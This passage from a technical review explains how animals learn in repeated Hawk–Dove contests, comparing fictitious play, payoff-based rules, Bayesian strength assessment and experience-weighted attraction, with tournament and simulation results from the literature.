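A constant step gives a less accurate belief than fictitious play when opponents do not change how they play. Against opponents who steadily play Hawk with probability 0.4, an estimate with a step of 0.1 keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Under fictitious play, the standard deviation is 0.05 after a hundred rounds and continues to fall. If an opponent's Hawk probability wanders at random, the best constant step is roughly the standard deviation of its change per round divided by the standard deviation of a single observation, which is 0.49 when q = 0.4. A step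 of 0.1 therefore suits an opponent whose probability typically shifts by 0.05 per round, and a step of about 0.02 suits one whose probability shifts by 0.01.

Forgetting also speeds up specialisation. For two smooth fictitious players with λ = 1, the mixed rest point is unstable, so small differences between them grow. If every observation counts equally, a small difference doubles only when the number of rounds has grown 19-fold, and a pair could contest a feeding site for years without visibly specialising. With a constant step of 0.1, which discounts older observations, the same difference doubles in about 30 rounds, and chance fluctuations keep creating new differences.

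In exact fictitious play, a short memory can instead keep two rivals in step. Suppose both remember only the last three contests, all of which were between Doves. They then repeat the cycle Hawk, Hawk, Dove, Dove forever, so they fight in half of all rounds and average a payoff of −0.5, even less than with a full memory. Valuing the resource differently no longer reliably breaks the pattern. Each animal's estimate of how often its rival plays Hawk can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so every threshold between 1/3 and 2/3 produces the same behaviour, and an animal that values the resource at 6 stays in step with one that values it at 4. Sela and Herreiner prove that pairs with any fixed memory length can miscoordinate permanently in a broad range of games.

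Fudenberg and Kreps mention a compromise in which the animal bases its estimate on a window of recent contests that grows more slowly than the whole history. If the window is the square root of the number of rounds, the animal uses its latest 10 contests after 100 rounds and its latest 100 after 10,000. It eventually discards everything it saw while its opponents were still changing, and its estimate keeps getting more accurate once they settle down. With a constant step, the estimate never becomes fully accurate, because the latest contest always has the same weight.

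People seem to differ in how much of the past they use to form beliefs about their opponents. Cheung and Friedman, in *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, fitted a belief-learning model to laboratory players and found that some weighted their whole history, as in fictitious play, others relied on the latest round, and some fell in between. Models with the same memory length for everyone fitted significantly worse and sometimes led to wrong conclusions.

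## Updating from beliefs about who would win a fight

In fictitious play and related models, both opponents are equally likely to win a fight. Real opponents differ in size, health and skill, so an animal that has lost three fights to the same rival has reason to expect to lose a fourth. Fighting ability is hard to judge by eye because it depends on nutrition and health as well as size, and some animals raise their hair or feathers to look bigger. Past fights are therefore a valuable source of information, though animals risk injury to get it.

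Let w be an animal's chance of winning a fight against a particular opponent. A fight is then worth wV − (1 − w)C on average. Against an opponent who plays Hawk with probability q, the payoff gap becomes:

payoff gap = q[wV − (1 − w)C] + (1 − q)V/2

When w = 1/2, this equals (C/2)(V/C − q). In the running example, the expected payoff of a fight is 14w − 10, which is positive only if w is above 0.714. Above that value, an animal does better playing Hawk than Dove whatever its opponent does. If w is 0.6, Hawk does better than Dove as long as the opponent plays Hawk less than 56% of the time. The weaker animal then has a w of 0.4, and Hawk is better for it only if the stronger one plays Hawk less than 31% of the time.

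### A rule based on estimated strength

Grewal, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game*, modelled two animals, A and B, that repeatedly contest a resource worth 1. Each has a fixed fighting ability between 0 and 1. If z is A's ability minus B's, A wins a fight with probability (1 + z)/2. Winners get hurt too, and the costs depend on y, the winner's ability minus the loser's:

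cost to the loser = L₀ + L₁y

cost to the winner = W₀ − W₁y

The weaker animal therefore suffers more than a stronger one would in its place, whether it wins or loses. Averaging over who wins gives the expected payoff from a fight:

for A: αz² + βz + γ

for B: αz² − βz + γ

where α = (W₁ − L₁)/2, β = (1 − W₀ + W₁ + L₀ + L₁)/2 and γ = (1 − W₀ − L₀)/2. A fight between equals is worth γ to each. This is the familiar (V − C)/2 with V = 1 and with the two base costs added together as C.

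The rule for updating p, an animal's probability of playing Hawk, uses only the sign of its expected payoff from fighting:

if it expects to gain from a fight: new p = p + k(1 − p)

if it expects to lose: new p = p − kp

Each update moves the probability of playing Hawk a fraction k of the way to 1 (always playing Hawk) or 0 (always playing Dove). Grewal and colleagues call this step size responsiveness.

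The animals know the costs but not z. Each starts with a bell-shaped belief about z, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around its initial estimate. After a fight it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the belief at each value of z by the probability of that result: (1 + z)/2 if A won and (1 − z)/2 if B won. The peak of the new curve is its new estimate. If the first estimate is 0, the peak after any number of fights is the z that solves:

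(A's wins)/(1 + z) − (A's losses)/(1 − z) = 100z

A single win for A moves the estimate from 0 to about 0.01. Both animals see the same fights, so if they start with the same belief, they always agree about z. Both start at p = 1, because animals that have just joined a group often fight a lot.

### Why cheap fights led to dominance and costly ones to sharing

Grewal and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with k = 0.1 and a true difference in ability of 0.3, so A wins 65% of fights. They ran the model with two sets of costs:

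| | Lower costs | Higher costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner's cost (W₀, W₁)** | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| **Loser's cost (L₀, L₁)** | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.6 |
| **Expected payoff from a fight if z is thought to be 0** | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| **A's true expected payoff from a fight** | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| **B's true expected payoff from a fight** | −0.15 | −0.41 |
| **Outcome** | A plays Hawk, B plays Dove | Both play Dove |

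In both cases A would gain from fighting and B would lose, so two animals that knew z would settle with A dominant. The simulated pairs ended differently because of their initial beliefs.

With lower costs, two animals that think they are equal each expect to gain 0.15 from a fight. Both stay at p = 1 and fight every round until the estimate of z passes 0.149, where B's expected payoff turns negative. This takes about 100 fights on average, or half the simulation, because the true difference is three standard deviations from the centre of the initial belief. If that belief had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.1, a dozen or so fights would be enough. Once B expects a negative payoff, its probability of playing Hawk falls by a tenth per round, while A keeps fighting.

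With higher costs, each animal expects to lose 0.05, so both begin to back down after the first round. The probability that both play Hawk is 1 in the first round, 0.81 in the second and 0.81² in the third. If neither animal's expected payoff changes sign, the average number of fights is:

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

A would start to play Hawk more often if its estimate passed 0.042. This requires five more wins than losses, which would take about 17 fights on average. A reaches that lead before the fighting stops in only about one pair in nine. In the rest, both animals end up playing Dove. Only fights provide information about z, so their estimates stop changing, and A never discovers that it could have taken the whole resource every time.

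The animals share here because they don't know which of them is stronger. At these costs, two animals that knew the true z would share only if it was less than 0.042, which means the stronger one wins at most 52% of fights. A slower response would also make sharing less likely. With k = 0.02, the pair would have about 25 fights before settling on Dove, usually enough for A to find out that it is stronger. But Grewal and colleagues point out that when responses are slow, a weak animal keeps getting injured after the results have shown that it is weaker. If k is too large, though, a strong animal can end up subordinate after a few unlucky defeats.

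### Comparison with the replicator step

Like the replicator step, this rule raises or lowers p according to an expected payoff, but it leaves out three things. One is the size of the payoff, so an animal that expects to gain 0.01 from a fight adjusts p as much as one that expects to gain 0.5.

The factor p(1 − p) is also missing, so an animal can leave p = 0 or p = 1. If an animal at p = 0 came to believe it would gain from fighting, its probability of playing Hawk would rise to k in the next round, whereas under the replicator step it would stay at 0. In practice, a pair that has settled on Dove stays there anyway, because neither animal is collecting evidence any more.

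The rule's most important omission is q, the probability that the opponent plays Hawk. The rule uses the expected payoff of a fight, but playing Hawk leads to a fight only if the opponent also plays Hawk. Against a Dove, Hawk earns 1 instead of 1/2. In the simulation with higher costs, an animal that thinks it is equal to its opponent expects Hawk to earn −0.05q + 0.5(1 − q) more than Dove. This is positive unless the opponent plays Hawk more than 91% of the time. A replicator step with the same beliefs would therefore push both animals away from Dove–Dove, which is not an equilibrium of the single contest, but Grewal and colleagues' rule takes them there.

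Grewal and colleagues know this and defend the rule by pointing to repeated play. They argue that when both animals expect to lose from fighting, the situation resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An animal that plays Hawk risks retaliation in later contests, so it does better to hold back, and when both hold back, they save energy and avoid injuries.

Animals following the rule never retaliate, which weakens this defence. Their probability of playing Hawk depends on what they think a fight is worth, and an opponent's aggression doesn't change that. Suppose an animal that always plays Hawk meets an equally strong rule-follower in the running example, with both starting at p = 1 and k = 0.1. The rule-follower backs down by a tenth per round, so the permanent Hawk has about ten fights, at an average loss of 3 each, and then collects 4 per round indefinitely. Two rule-followers have fewer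 fights but end up with only 2 each per round. By the sixteenth round, the permanent Hawk has earned more than a rule-follower earns against another rule-follower. A population that uses the rule can therefore be invaded if the same two animals meet enough times.

### When sharing is stable

Three of the same researchers later tested the argument directly. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (Hall, Porter and Dawkins, 2019) reports tournaments between strategies for repeated contests, including some strategies that do retaliate. The resource is again worth 1. A fight reduces the winner's payoff by 0.1 and the loser's by 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2, depending on the tournament. Pairs play 1,000 rounds, with each round's payoff counting 0.5% less than the one before, and the stronger animal's advantage varies from pair to pair.

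In one set of tournaments, some strategies used exact knowledge of the animal's chance of winning. One of these, "Selfish", is close to Grewal and colleagues' rule because it always plays Dove if a fight has a negative expected payoff. When losing a fight reduced an animal's payoff by 1.2, two Selfish animals never fought. They shared the resource unless the stronger animal would win more than about 81% of fights, in which case the stronger animal took it all. Their average payoff over the whole contest was 99.3, but a rare "Bully", which plays Hawk against weaker opponents and Dove against stronger ones, earned 131.5 against Selfish animals.

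Only one pure strategy was an ESS at all three cost levels. Hall and colleagues call it PD Tit for Tat, after the prisoner's dilemma. If both animals would gain from a fight but the stronger would gain less than its half-share of the resource, both play Tit for Tat, which starts with Dove and then copies the opponent's last action. If the weaker animal would lose from a fight, the stronger always plays Hawk and the weaker always plays Dove. The table shows how two animals with this strategy behave, depending on the stronger one's chance of winning:

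| Cost of losing | They share | They fight in almost every round | One dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50–64% | 64–82% | Above 82% |
| 0.6 | 50–60% | Never | Above 60% |
| 1.2 | Never | Never | Always |

Hall and colleagues found that sharing is stable only when fights do little harm and the animals are similar in strength. The animals share when both expect to gain from fighting, and the range of abilities over which they share shrinks to nothing as fights become more harmful. Grewal and colleagues found almost the reverse. In their model, animals share when both expect to lose from fighting, and the range widens as fights become more harmful.

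The disagreement depends on whether a threat to fight back is credible. If a fight is worth 0.1 to the weaker animal, it does better by fighting back than by yielding, which earns nothing. The stronger animal can therefore expect a fight whenever it is aggressive, and it prefers to share if a fight is worth less to it than half the resource. But if a fight is worth −0.1 to the weaker animal, its best response to aggression is to yield, and the stronger animal can take the whole resource without resistance. The middle column of the table covers pairs in which the threat is credible but too weak to deter the stronger animal, which earns more than half the resource by fighting.

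Equally matched animals can expect to gain from a fight only if the winner's and loser's costs add up to less than the value of the resource, which is the case where V is above C. When V is below C, as in the running example, two animals that use PD Tit for Tat always end in dominance, even if their abilities are almost identical. Selten's theorem likewise rules out a mixed ESS when the two contestants always have different roles.

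Sharing can still survive in costly contests if animals carry out threats even when doing so hurts them. A strategy called Grim plays Dove until its opponent plays Hawk, and then plays Hawk forever. In tournaments where no animal knew its chance of winning, no other strategy did better against a population of Grim than Grim itself. An animal that starts a fight to find out whether it is stronger faces a fight in every later round. This is the retaliation Grewal and colleagues had in mind. It protects sharing only partly, because strategies such as Tit for Tat or always playing Dove do just as well among Grim animals and could spread by chance. Some strategies can also invade when the animals using them know fighting ability exactly, since those animals know in advance which opponents to leave alone.

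When losing reduced an animal's payoff by 1.2, Hall and colleagues found another possible ESS among the informed and simple strategies. It is a mix of 87% Pavlov, which switches between Hawk and Dove depending on the result of the last round, and 13% of a variant that treats a won fight as a success. These animals earned 94.3 on average, slightly less than animals earned under stable dominance.

### How long to keep testing an opponent

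Animals rarely know fighting ability exactly, so Hall and colleagues also compared strategies in which animals learn from fights. They represent an animal's belief about its chance of winning as a beta distribution. The animal updates its average estimate by counting wins and losses, much as a player in fictitious play counts an opponent's actions. The starting weight on losing is 1, and the starting weight on winning, a, differs between strategies.

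The learners use PD Tit for Tat with their current belief in place of the true chance of winning a fight. Hall and colleagues tried four ways to do this. Some learners act on the mean of the belief and others on the median. A third kind uses a high quantile, so it plays Hawk until the belief gives, for example, a 95% probability that Hawk is a mistake. The rest choose randomly between Hawk and Dove, weighted by how likely each is to be right. Each kind had four levels of aggression, and the resulting 16 learning strategies competed against each other and against nine strategies that ignore strength.

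Hall and colleagues made learners that had used Hawk throughout the early fights play Dove twice before switching to Tit for Tat, so that they could start sharing. Otherwise, the opponent might still be copying the learner's last Hawk, and the two would go on fighting, or take turns playing Hawk, indefinitely.

At all three cost levels, five learning strategies resisted invasion by all strategies except those that earned the same. All five start with Hawk and back down only after repeated defeats. Two act on the mean, one starting with a = 5 and the other with a = 9, as if they had already won four or eight fights. A third acts on the median and also starts with a = 9. The other two wait until they are 90% or 95% sure before backing down.

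When losing costs 1.2, the learner switches from Hawk to Dove as soon as its estimated chance of winning drops below one half. For learners that act on the mean, this happens when losses exceed wins by a fixed number, equal to the starting value of a. The course of a contest between two such animals then follows from the standard formulas for a random walk:

| Starting value of a | Excess losses before yielding | Average fights, equal abilities | Average fights, stronger wins 65% | Chance that the stronger of these ends up dominant |
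|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 65% |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 96% |
| 9 | 9 | 81 | 30 | 99.6% |
| 13 | 13 | 169 | 43 | Over 99.9% |

An animal with an unbiased starting belief (a = 1) gives up if it loses the first fight. If it is the stronger animal, with a 65% chance of winning each fight, it has a 35% chance of becoming subordinate for the rest of the contest. Starting with a = 5 lowers that risk to 4% but requires 14 more fights. Raising a from 5 to 9 requires another 15 fights and lowers the risk by less than 4 percentage points. In the tournaments, moderately aggressive learners did better than unbiased ones, and also better than the most aggressive ones when fights were costly.

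Learners that use a higher quantile tolerate more early defeats before yielding. At the same cost, an animal that requires 90% confidence yields after losing its first three fights, and one that requires 95% yields after losing its first four. Hall and colleagues found, consistent with the table, that assessment took longest when the animals' chances of winning were close to the point where the best behaviour changes.

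An animal can therefore do better by overestimating its chance of winning than by judging it correctly. The optimistic animal collects evidence that an unbiased one would miss, and that evidence determines who gets the resource in hundreds of later rounds. The advantage depends on how many rounds remain, so an assessment that takes 15 fights would not help two animals that will meet only five times.

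Both models assume that fighting ability stays constant. Grewal and colleagues consider this reasonable for flocks of chickens, which fight heavily at first and then live in relative peace. It fits red deer stags poorly, because a stag that has spent weeks defending females with little time to eat may lose to a rival it beat earlier in the season. An animal whose ability changes like this would have to keep testing its opponents or give less weight to old results. Costs are also hard to measure in the field, and Grewal and colleagues did not fit their model to data.

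### Learning one's place in a group

Pairwise learning may not produce a ranking, because A can dominate B and B dominate C while A and C share. An animal in a group must also decide how much to infer about other opponents from a fight with one. The review *Game theory in biology* distinguishes two approaches to modelling dominance. In one, animals assess relative strength separately in each contest. The other relies on winner and loser effects, in which a victory or defeat changes an animal's chances against opponents it has not met.

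Olof Leimar combined both in a 2021 model, which Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, describe and extend. Each animal can be aggressive or submissive, and its log-odds of being aggressive towards a particular opponent are the sum of three parts:

log-odds = f × general tendency + (1 − f) × tendency towards this opponent + response to the opponent's apparent strength

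The animal learns both tendencies from rewards and penalties. It estimates the reward it will get, and a result better or worse than this estimate changes its readiness to repeat the action. It never calculates a probability of winning, so this is partly a payoff-based rule. But stronger animals suffer less in fights, so the payoffs carry information about relative strength. If one animal's ability is a standard deviation above the other's, a round of fighting does 0.61 units of damage to the stronger animal and 1.65 to the weaker. The animals also observe each other's strength, and about half of the variation in these observations reflects real differences.

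The number f determines how far experience with one opponent carries over to others. At f = 0, a defeat changes the loser's behaviour only towards the winner. At f = 1, the animal learns a single level of aggression for everyone, so every defeat makes it more submissive to the whole group.

Leimar and Bshary let the learning rates and f evolve in simulated populations of 2,000 groups of eight competitors. Dominance hierarchies formed in all 12 cases they studied, and stronger animals tended to rank higher. The great majority of pairs settled their relationship in their first contest, which could last for several rounds, so most of the damage occurred early in the season. Animals of low or middle rank were harmed most.

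Evolution favoured stronger loser effects when animals of every rank could achieve some reproductive success without fighting for it. Leimar and Bshary interpret these effects as a way for likely losers to opt out of contests over rank. A seeming overreaction to a single defeat may therefore be a good response for a weak animal with other ways to reproduce.

Learners in small groups can evolve a bias in how they value their actions. In *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) found that in many cases selection leads the population to a level of bias at which animals with slightly more or less bias do better than the majority. The population can then evolve to contain several kinds of learner.

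In a large group, learning about every opponent through direct contests takes a long time. Doi and Nakamaru (2023), in *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy*, studied animals that can also learn from other animals' contests. In transitive inference, an animal that has lost to one opponent, and has seen that opponent lose to a third animal, concludes that the third animal is stronger than itself and plays Dove against it. They compared this with a simpler rule under which an animal considers only its own record against the opponent, playing Hawk if it has won more often than it has lost and Dove if it has lost more often. Under both rules, an animal with no relevant information plays Hawk with probability V/C.

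In their main simulations V = 4 and C = 30, so this probability is 0.13. Two strangers fight in only 2% of first meetings. In 23%, one plays Hawk and the other Dove, and both remember the Hawk as the winner. More than nine in ten first victories therefore happen without a fight and provide no information about strength. The winner still plays Hawk next time and the loser plays Dove, which adds another win to the same record. If C were 5, about two thirds of first victories would come from fights.

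Doi and Nakamaru cite earlier work by Nakamaru and Sasaki, who found that selection favours accurate assessment when C is only slightly above V, and quick agreement on a ranking, even an inaccurate one, when C is much higher. Transitive inference produces agreement faster than the simpler rule. In groups of 10 to 50 animals that remembered 14 contests each and met each opponent about twice, it usually replaced the simpler rule, although the simpler rule did somewhat better in groups of 30 or more than in smaller ones.

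Tracking four particular members of the group worked about as well as tracking all 35, because the animals' memory was limited anyway. But it was important that every animal tracked the same members, because two animals that rely on different contests may each conclude that they are the stronger, and then both play Hawk.

A ranking can prevent fights even when individuals don't differ in strength. In Huang and Wu (2022), *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchies*, a convention assigns each of the identical individuals a rank, and they play Hawk against those below them and Dove against those above. If they can remember enough of the others, a complete ranking gives the population its highest total payoff. But Huang and Wu take the ranking as given, while Doi and Nakamaru's animals have to build one from experience.

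Doi and Nakamaru also tested whether a rule could resist invasion once every animal used it. In groups of 40, transitive inference resisted invasion if the animals all followed the same four or eight members, but other rules could replace it if each animal followed its own random selection. The simpler rule, based only on an animal's own contests, also resisted invasion, so the rule a population ends up with can depend on the one it started with.

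## Choosing between payoff-based and belief-based rules

Payoff-based and belief-based rules draw different information from the same contest, and they differ in what an animal has to know before it starts:

| Rule | What the animal observes | What it remembers | What it must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross's rule | Its own action and payoff | Its probability of playing Hawk | The lowest and highest possible payoffs |
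| Harley's relative payoff sum | Its own action and payoff | A running total for each action | The lowest possible payoff |
| Fictitious play | Its opponent's action | A count of Hawks and a count of Doves | V/C |
| Grewal and colleagues' rule | Who won each fight | An estimate of relative strength | V and the costs of fighting |

Most of these rules need little arithmetic, so advance knowledge is usually the harder requirement. Suppose everyone in a large population believes that V/C is 0.5 when it is really 0.4. Fictitious play then moves the average probability of Hawk to 0.5, where Hawk earns 0.5 less than Dove, and nothing in the rule corrects the mistake. Cross learners in the same population move towards 0.4, because they respond to the payoffs they actually receive.

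Some rules lie between these families. They respond to payoffs but include the foregone payoff, which is what the other action would have earned. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *A model for the evolution of reinforcement learning in fluctuating games*, mention that an animal could get this information by watching others or by reasoning from cues in its surroundings. In Hawk–Dove, reasoning is easier after playing Hawk. A Hawk that meets a Dove knows that displaying would have earned it V/2, and one that meets a Hawk knows that displaying would have earned it nothing. But a Dove that gives way to a Hawk can't tell who would have won the fight. It can only use the average payoff of a fight, −3 in the running example, which is right only if the two are equally strong.

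### One model for both families

In 1999 the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho combined the two families in a model they called experience-weighted attraction. The animal keeps an "attraction" for each action, M_H for Hawk and M_D for Dove, and a measure of experience, n. Dridi and Lehmann (2014), in *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules*, set out the model in a form that suits animals. After each contest:

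new n = 1 + ρn

new M_H = (φ × n × M_H + weight × Hawk's payoff against this opponent)/(new n)

M_D changes in the same way, using Dove's payoff. The weight is 1 for the action the animal took and δ for the other action, so δ measures how much foregone payoffs count. The parameters φ and ρ control how fast old attractions and old experience fade. The animal then plays Hawk with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(M_H − M_D)))

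where λ is its sensitivity to payoffs, as in smooth fictitious play.

When φ, ρ and δ all equal 1, each attraction is the average payoff that action would have earned so far, and the model is smooth fictitious play. When δ is 0, attractions are updated using only the payoffs the animal received. The model becomes Harley's rule when δ and ρ are both 0 and the animal chooses actions in proportion to their attractions instead of using the exponential formula.

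Suppose an animal starts with both attractions at 1, so that p = 0.5, and n, φ, ρ and λ are also 1. It plays Dove and meets a Dove. It receives 2, and Hawk would have earned 4. The new n is 2, and M_D becomes (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 at either extreme. With δ = 0, M_H becomes 1/2 = 0.5, and p falls to 0.27. With δ = 1, M_H becomes (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, and p rises to 0.73. The other outcomes follow in the same way:

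| Own action | Opponent's action | New p with δ = 0 | New p with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Dove | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Dove | Hawk | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Dove | Dove | 0.27 | 0.73 |

With δ = 1, the new probability depends only on what the opponent did. With δ = 0, it also depends on what the animal itself did. The two rules give the same result after a fight, because playing Dove would have earned 0, and they differ most after two Doves meet. These steps are large because the animal has little experience. If n were 19, a meeting between two Doves would move p only to 0.475 or 0.525, depending on δ.

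Dridi and Lehmann's 2015 paper gives the expected motion for a version in which attractions keep growing, so that choices become more decisive with time. If π_H and π_D are the expected payoffs of Hawk and Dove against the current opponent, p changes at a rate proportional to:

p(1 − p) × [π_H × (p + δ(1 − p)) − π_D × (1 − p + δp)]

With δ = 1, both payoffs have a weight of 1, which gives the replicator equation. With δ = 0, each payoff counts only as often as the animal takes that action, so frequent actions get more reinforcement. Cross's rule also uses only received payoffs but avoids this problem, because a payoff moves p further when it comes from an action the animal rarely takes.

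When both animals almost always play Dove, the expression in square brackets in this formula is close to δV − V/2. Mutual Dove play is therefore stable if δ, the attention to foregone payoffs, is below one half, whatever the values of V and C. In the running example, a large population of identical learners settles at a Hawk probability of 0.40 with δ = 1, 0.38 with δ = 0.75 and 0.33 with δ = 0.5. With δ at 0.4 or below, everyone ends up playing Dove.

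### How similar the two families are

Hopkins (2002), in *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, found that smooth fictitious play and reinforcement learning with some experimentation are much more similar than economists had thought. The expected motion of each is the replicator equation plus a disturbance.

Hawk–Dove shows why. Under smooth fictitious play, the log-odds of playing Hawk equal λ times the payoff gap at the animal's estimate of q. After n observations, one more contest moves that estimate about 1/n of the way towards the opponent's true q. The expected change in p is therefore approximately:

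(1/n) × p(1 − p) × [λ × payoff gap − ln(p/(1 − p))]

The payoff gap here is the true one. The first term in the brackets gives a replicator step of size λ/n, and the second pulls p towards 0.5. A Cross learner that experiments likewise combines a replicator step with a pull towards a fixed probability.

The pull explains why noisy learners miss the equilibrium. In *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk–dove game*, Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017) predict that noise makes a mixing population play Hawk less often than the replicator equation implies. In the running example, noise makes the population play Hawk more often, because V/C is below one half and the pull is upwards.

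According to Hopkins, if a mixed equilibrium is locally stable under smooth fictitious play, it is also locally stable under the disturbed form of reinforcement. The main observable difference is that fictitious play learns faster. In a large population with V = 4, C = 10 and λ = 1, smooth fictitious play halves the distance from the rest point when the number of observations grows by about 36%, which takes another 36 contests after the first 100. Under Harley's rule with perfect memory, accumulated payoffs have to grow elevenfold to halve the distance, which at that stage takes more than a thousand contests.

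Expected motion also leaves out random variation, which is much smaller for an animal that sees its opponent's action. For the Cross learner described earlier, with p = 0.5 and opponents who played Hawk half the time, the standard deviation of a single change was about 18 times the average fall. For an animal that takes a replicator step of the same average size but calculates the gap from its latest opponent's action, the standard deviation is 5 times the average. The trend exceeds the accumulated random variation after about 25 contests for this animal and after about 330 for the Cross learner.

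The families are also linked through averages over time. Josef Hofbauer, Sylvain Sorin and Yannick Viossat (2009), in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, showed that the time average of a replicator path behaves in the long run like a path of the best-reply dynamics. In the best-reply dynamics, the continuous-time counterpart of fictitious play, behaviour moves steadily towards whichever action is currently best.

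In Hawk–Dove, the payoff gap is linear in q, so the steps add up to a response to the opponent's whole record. The same linearity turned the replicator step with a belief into smooth fictitious play. Payoffs can still differ when time averages are equal. Two identical animals that follow the replicator equation exactly mix independently at 0.4 and earn 1.2 each, while two fictitious players who always choose the same action as each other earn zero on average.

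The similarity between payoff-based and belief-based rules is more useful in a large population. In a 1995 paper on aggregation, Hopkins placed the replicator equation, fictitious play and a family of reinforcement rules in one class of population dynamics, and proved that every regular ESS (a category that excludes certain borderline cases) is stable under all of them. The Hawk–Dove equilibrium is a regular ESS, so the result applies to the population's average probability of playing Hawk. When an animal meets many different opponents, the choice between the two kinds of rule therefore affects how quickly that average gets close to V/C more than whether it does.

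### Which rule wins when rules compete

A rule that learns faster may still lose to another rule under natural selection. In Dridi and Lehmann's 2015 paper, trial and error (δ = 0) competed with learning from full foregone payoffs (δ = 1). The animals faced a game that changed at random between Hawk–Dove, a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. They couldn't tell which game they were playing, so only the average payoffs mattered in the long run. In one set of simulations, those averages formed a Hawk–Dove game.

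Its payoffs were V = 5 and C = 6 in the notation used here, so the mixed equilibrium was at 0.83. Their analysis covers only games with V/C above one half, which excludes the running example. The main simulations used 500 rounds per lifetime and a high sensitivity, λ = 10. An animal that "started with Hawk" played it with probability 0.85 in the first round, and one that "started with Dove" played Hawk with probability 0.15. The last column gives results for the version with growing attractions and for one in which attractions are averages, as in smooth fictitious play:

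| Partners | Trial-and-error learners started with | Foregone-payoff learners started with | Final share of trial-and-error learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for life | Hawk | Dove | 97%, 98% |
| One for life | Dove | Hawk | 1%, 1% |
| A new one every round | Hawk | Dove | 18%, 11% |
| A new one every round | Dove | Hawk | 7%, 5% |

When animals keep one partner for life, the rule that starts out more hawkish wins. Two animals with the same rule average V/2 = 2.5 each, because they end up as a Hawk and a Dove or, in some trial-and-error pairs, as two Doves. When animals with different rules are paired, the one that starts with Hawk becomes the permanent Hawk and earns 5, while its partner earns nothing. A rare hawkish learner therefore earns twice as much as the residents. The two rules never began with the same preference in these Hawk–Dove simulations, so the results for lifelong partners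 are evidence about starting preferences and provide little information about the value of using foregone payoffs.

If attending to foregone payoffs carries a cost, the cost has to exceed V/2 before trial and error wins from a dovish start.

The results for changing partners are better evidence about the rules, because trial and error lost from both starting points. Trial-and-error learners played Dove too often, even when they began by preferring Hawk, and the others took advantage of this. The trial-and-error learners did not disappear, because animals that play Dove can persist in a population that plays Hawk too often.

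When V exceeds C, the Hawk–Dove contest becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and there trial and error had an advantage. Two trial-and-error partners can learn to cooperate because the positive payoff from mutual cooperation reinforces it, whereas an animal that considers foregone payoffs always sees that defecting would have earned more. Trial-and-error learners also stopped cooperating with partners who defected, so others could not exploit them for long. This advantage disappeared when lives were short and animals were less sensitive to payoffs, because trial-and-error learners then had too little time to learn to defect against defectors.

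Earlier studies seem to conflict over which learning rule is evolutionarily stable. According to Dridi and Lehmann, Jens Josephson in 2008 compared a continuum of rules, from pure trial and error to full use of foregone payoffs, and found that rules that gave foregone payoffs a high weight were evolutionarily stable most of the time. In 2009, Steven Hamblin and Luc-Alain Giraldeau found that Harley's relative payoff sum could be the evolutionarily stable rule in a producer–scrounger game, where some animals find food and others take a share of it.

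These studies compared different rules under different conditions. Josephson's animals met at random, and the result matches what Dridi and Lehmann found for changing partners. Hamblin and Giraldeau compared Harley's rule with a rule that had perfect memory in a changing environment, and Harley's rule did better mainly because it adapted more quickly. Their result therefore favours forgetting past experience, which a belief-based rule can also do. Dridi and Lehmann gave both of their rules the same memory and mostly compared behaviour after learning had finished, which removed the advantage of adapting quickly.

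### How others can exploit a learner

An animal that always learns the best reply to its companions can end up with whichever role they don't take. The success of hawkish starters with lifelong partners is one example of this problem. In the groups that McNamara and colleagues simulated, a member that overvalued the resource earned more than companions that valued it accurately.

In a group of five with V = 4 and C = 10, play settles with two Hawks earning 2.25 each per contest and three Doves earning 1 each. Suppose one of the Doves switches to Hawk and persists. Each of the three Hawks now earns 0.5, so the new Hawk loses 0.5 per contest compared with staying a Dove. But either of the original Hawks could now earn 1 by switching to Dove. If one of them learns this and switches, the new Hawk earns 2.25, which is 1.25 more per contest than it earned as a Dove, for as long as the new arrangement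 lasts. It recovers its losses in less than half the time that the original Hawk took to switch. In a group of 100, a successful switch from Dove to Hawk gains only 0.05 per contest.

McNamara and colleagues compare the stubborn animal to the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to an action and the other then chooses the best reply. The leader's action need not be the best reply to what the follower does. In their simulations, overvaluing the resource was enough to produce this commitment, even if the animal didn't recognise its companions or have any idea of what they believed.

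Once the bias had evolved, most animals would have received a slightly higher payoff per contest from Dove than from Hawk. Still, none of them would have benefited from playing Dove more often, because the others would have responded by playing Hawk more. McNamara and colleagues suggest that when there is little time to learn, selection might act on the initial tendency to play Hawk instead of on the value of rewards. An initial bias of this kind decided the contests between lifelong partners in Dridi and Lehmann's simulations.

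The learners in these groups responded to their own payoffs, but a stubborn rival can also steer a fictitious player, who responds to beliefs about opponents. Fudenberg and Takahashi (2011), in *Heterogeneous beliefs and local information in stochastic fictitious play*, note that the short-sightedness of smooth fictitious play is usually justified by a large population with random matching. The same condition applies to Cross's and Harley's rules.

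### Deciding from a small sample

Two large populations that meet only each other usually split into one of Hawks and one of Doves, but decisions based on small samples can prevent this. In the model that Arigapudi and colleagues used to show it, individuals occasionally leave and newcomers replace them. Each newcomer takes a small sample, chooses an action and keeps it. They compared a belief-based and a payoff-based version:

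- **Action sampling:** the newcomer observes the actions of a few opponents and chooses the best reply to that sample.
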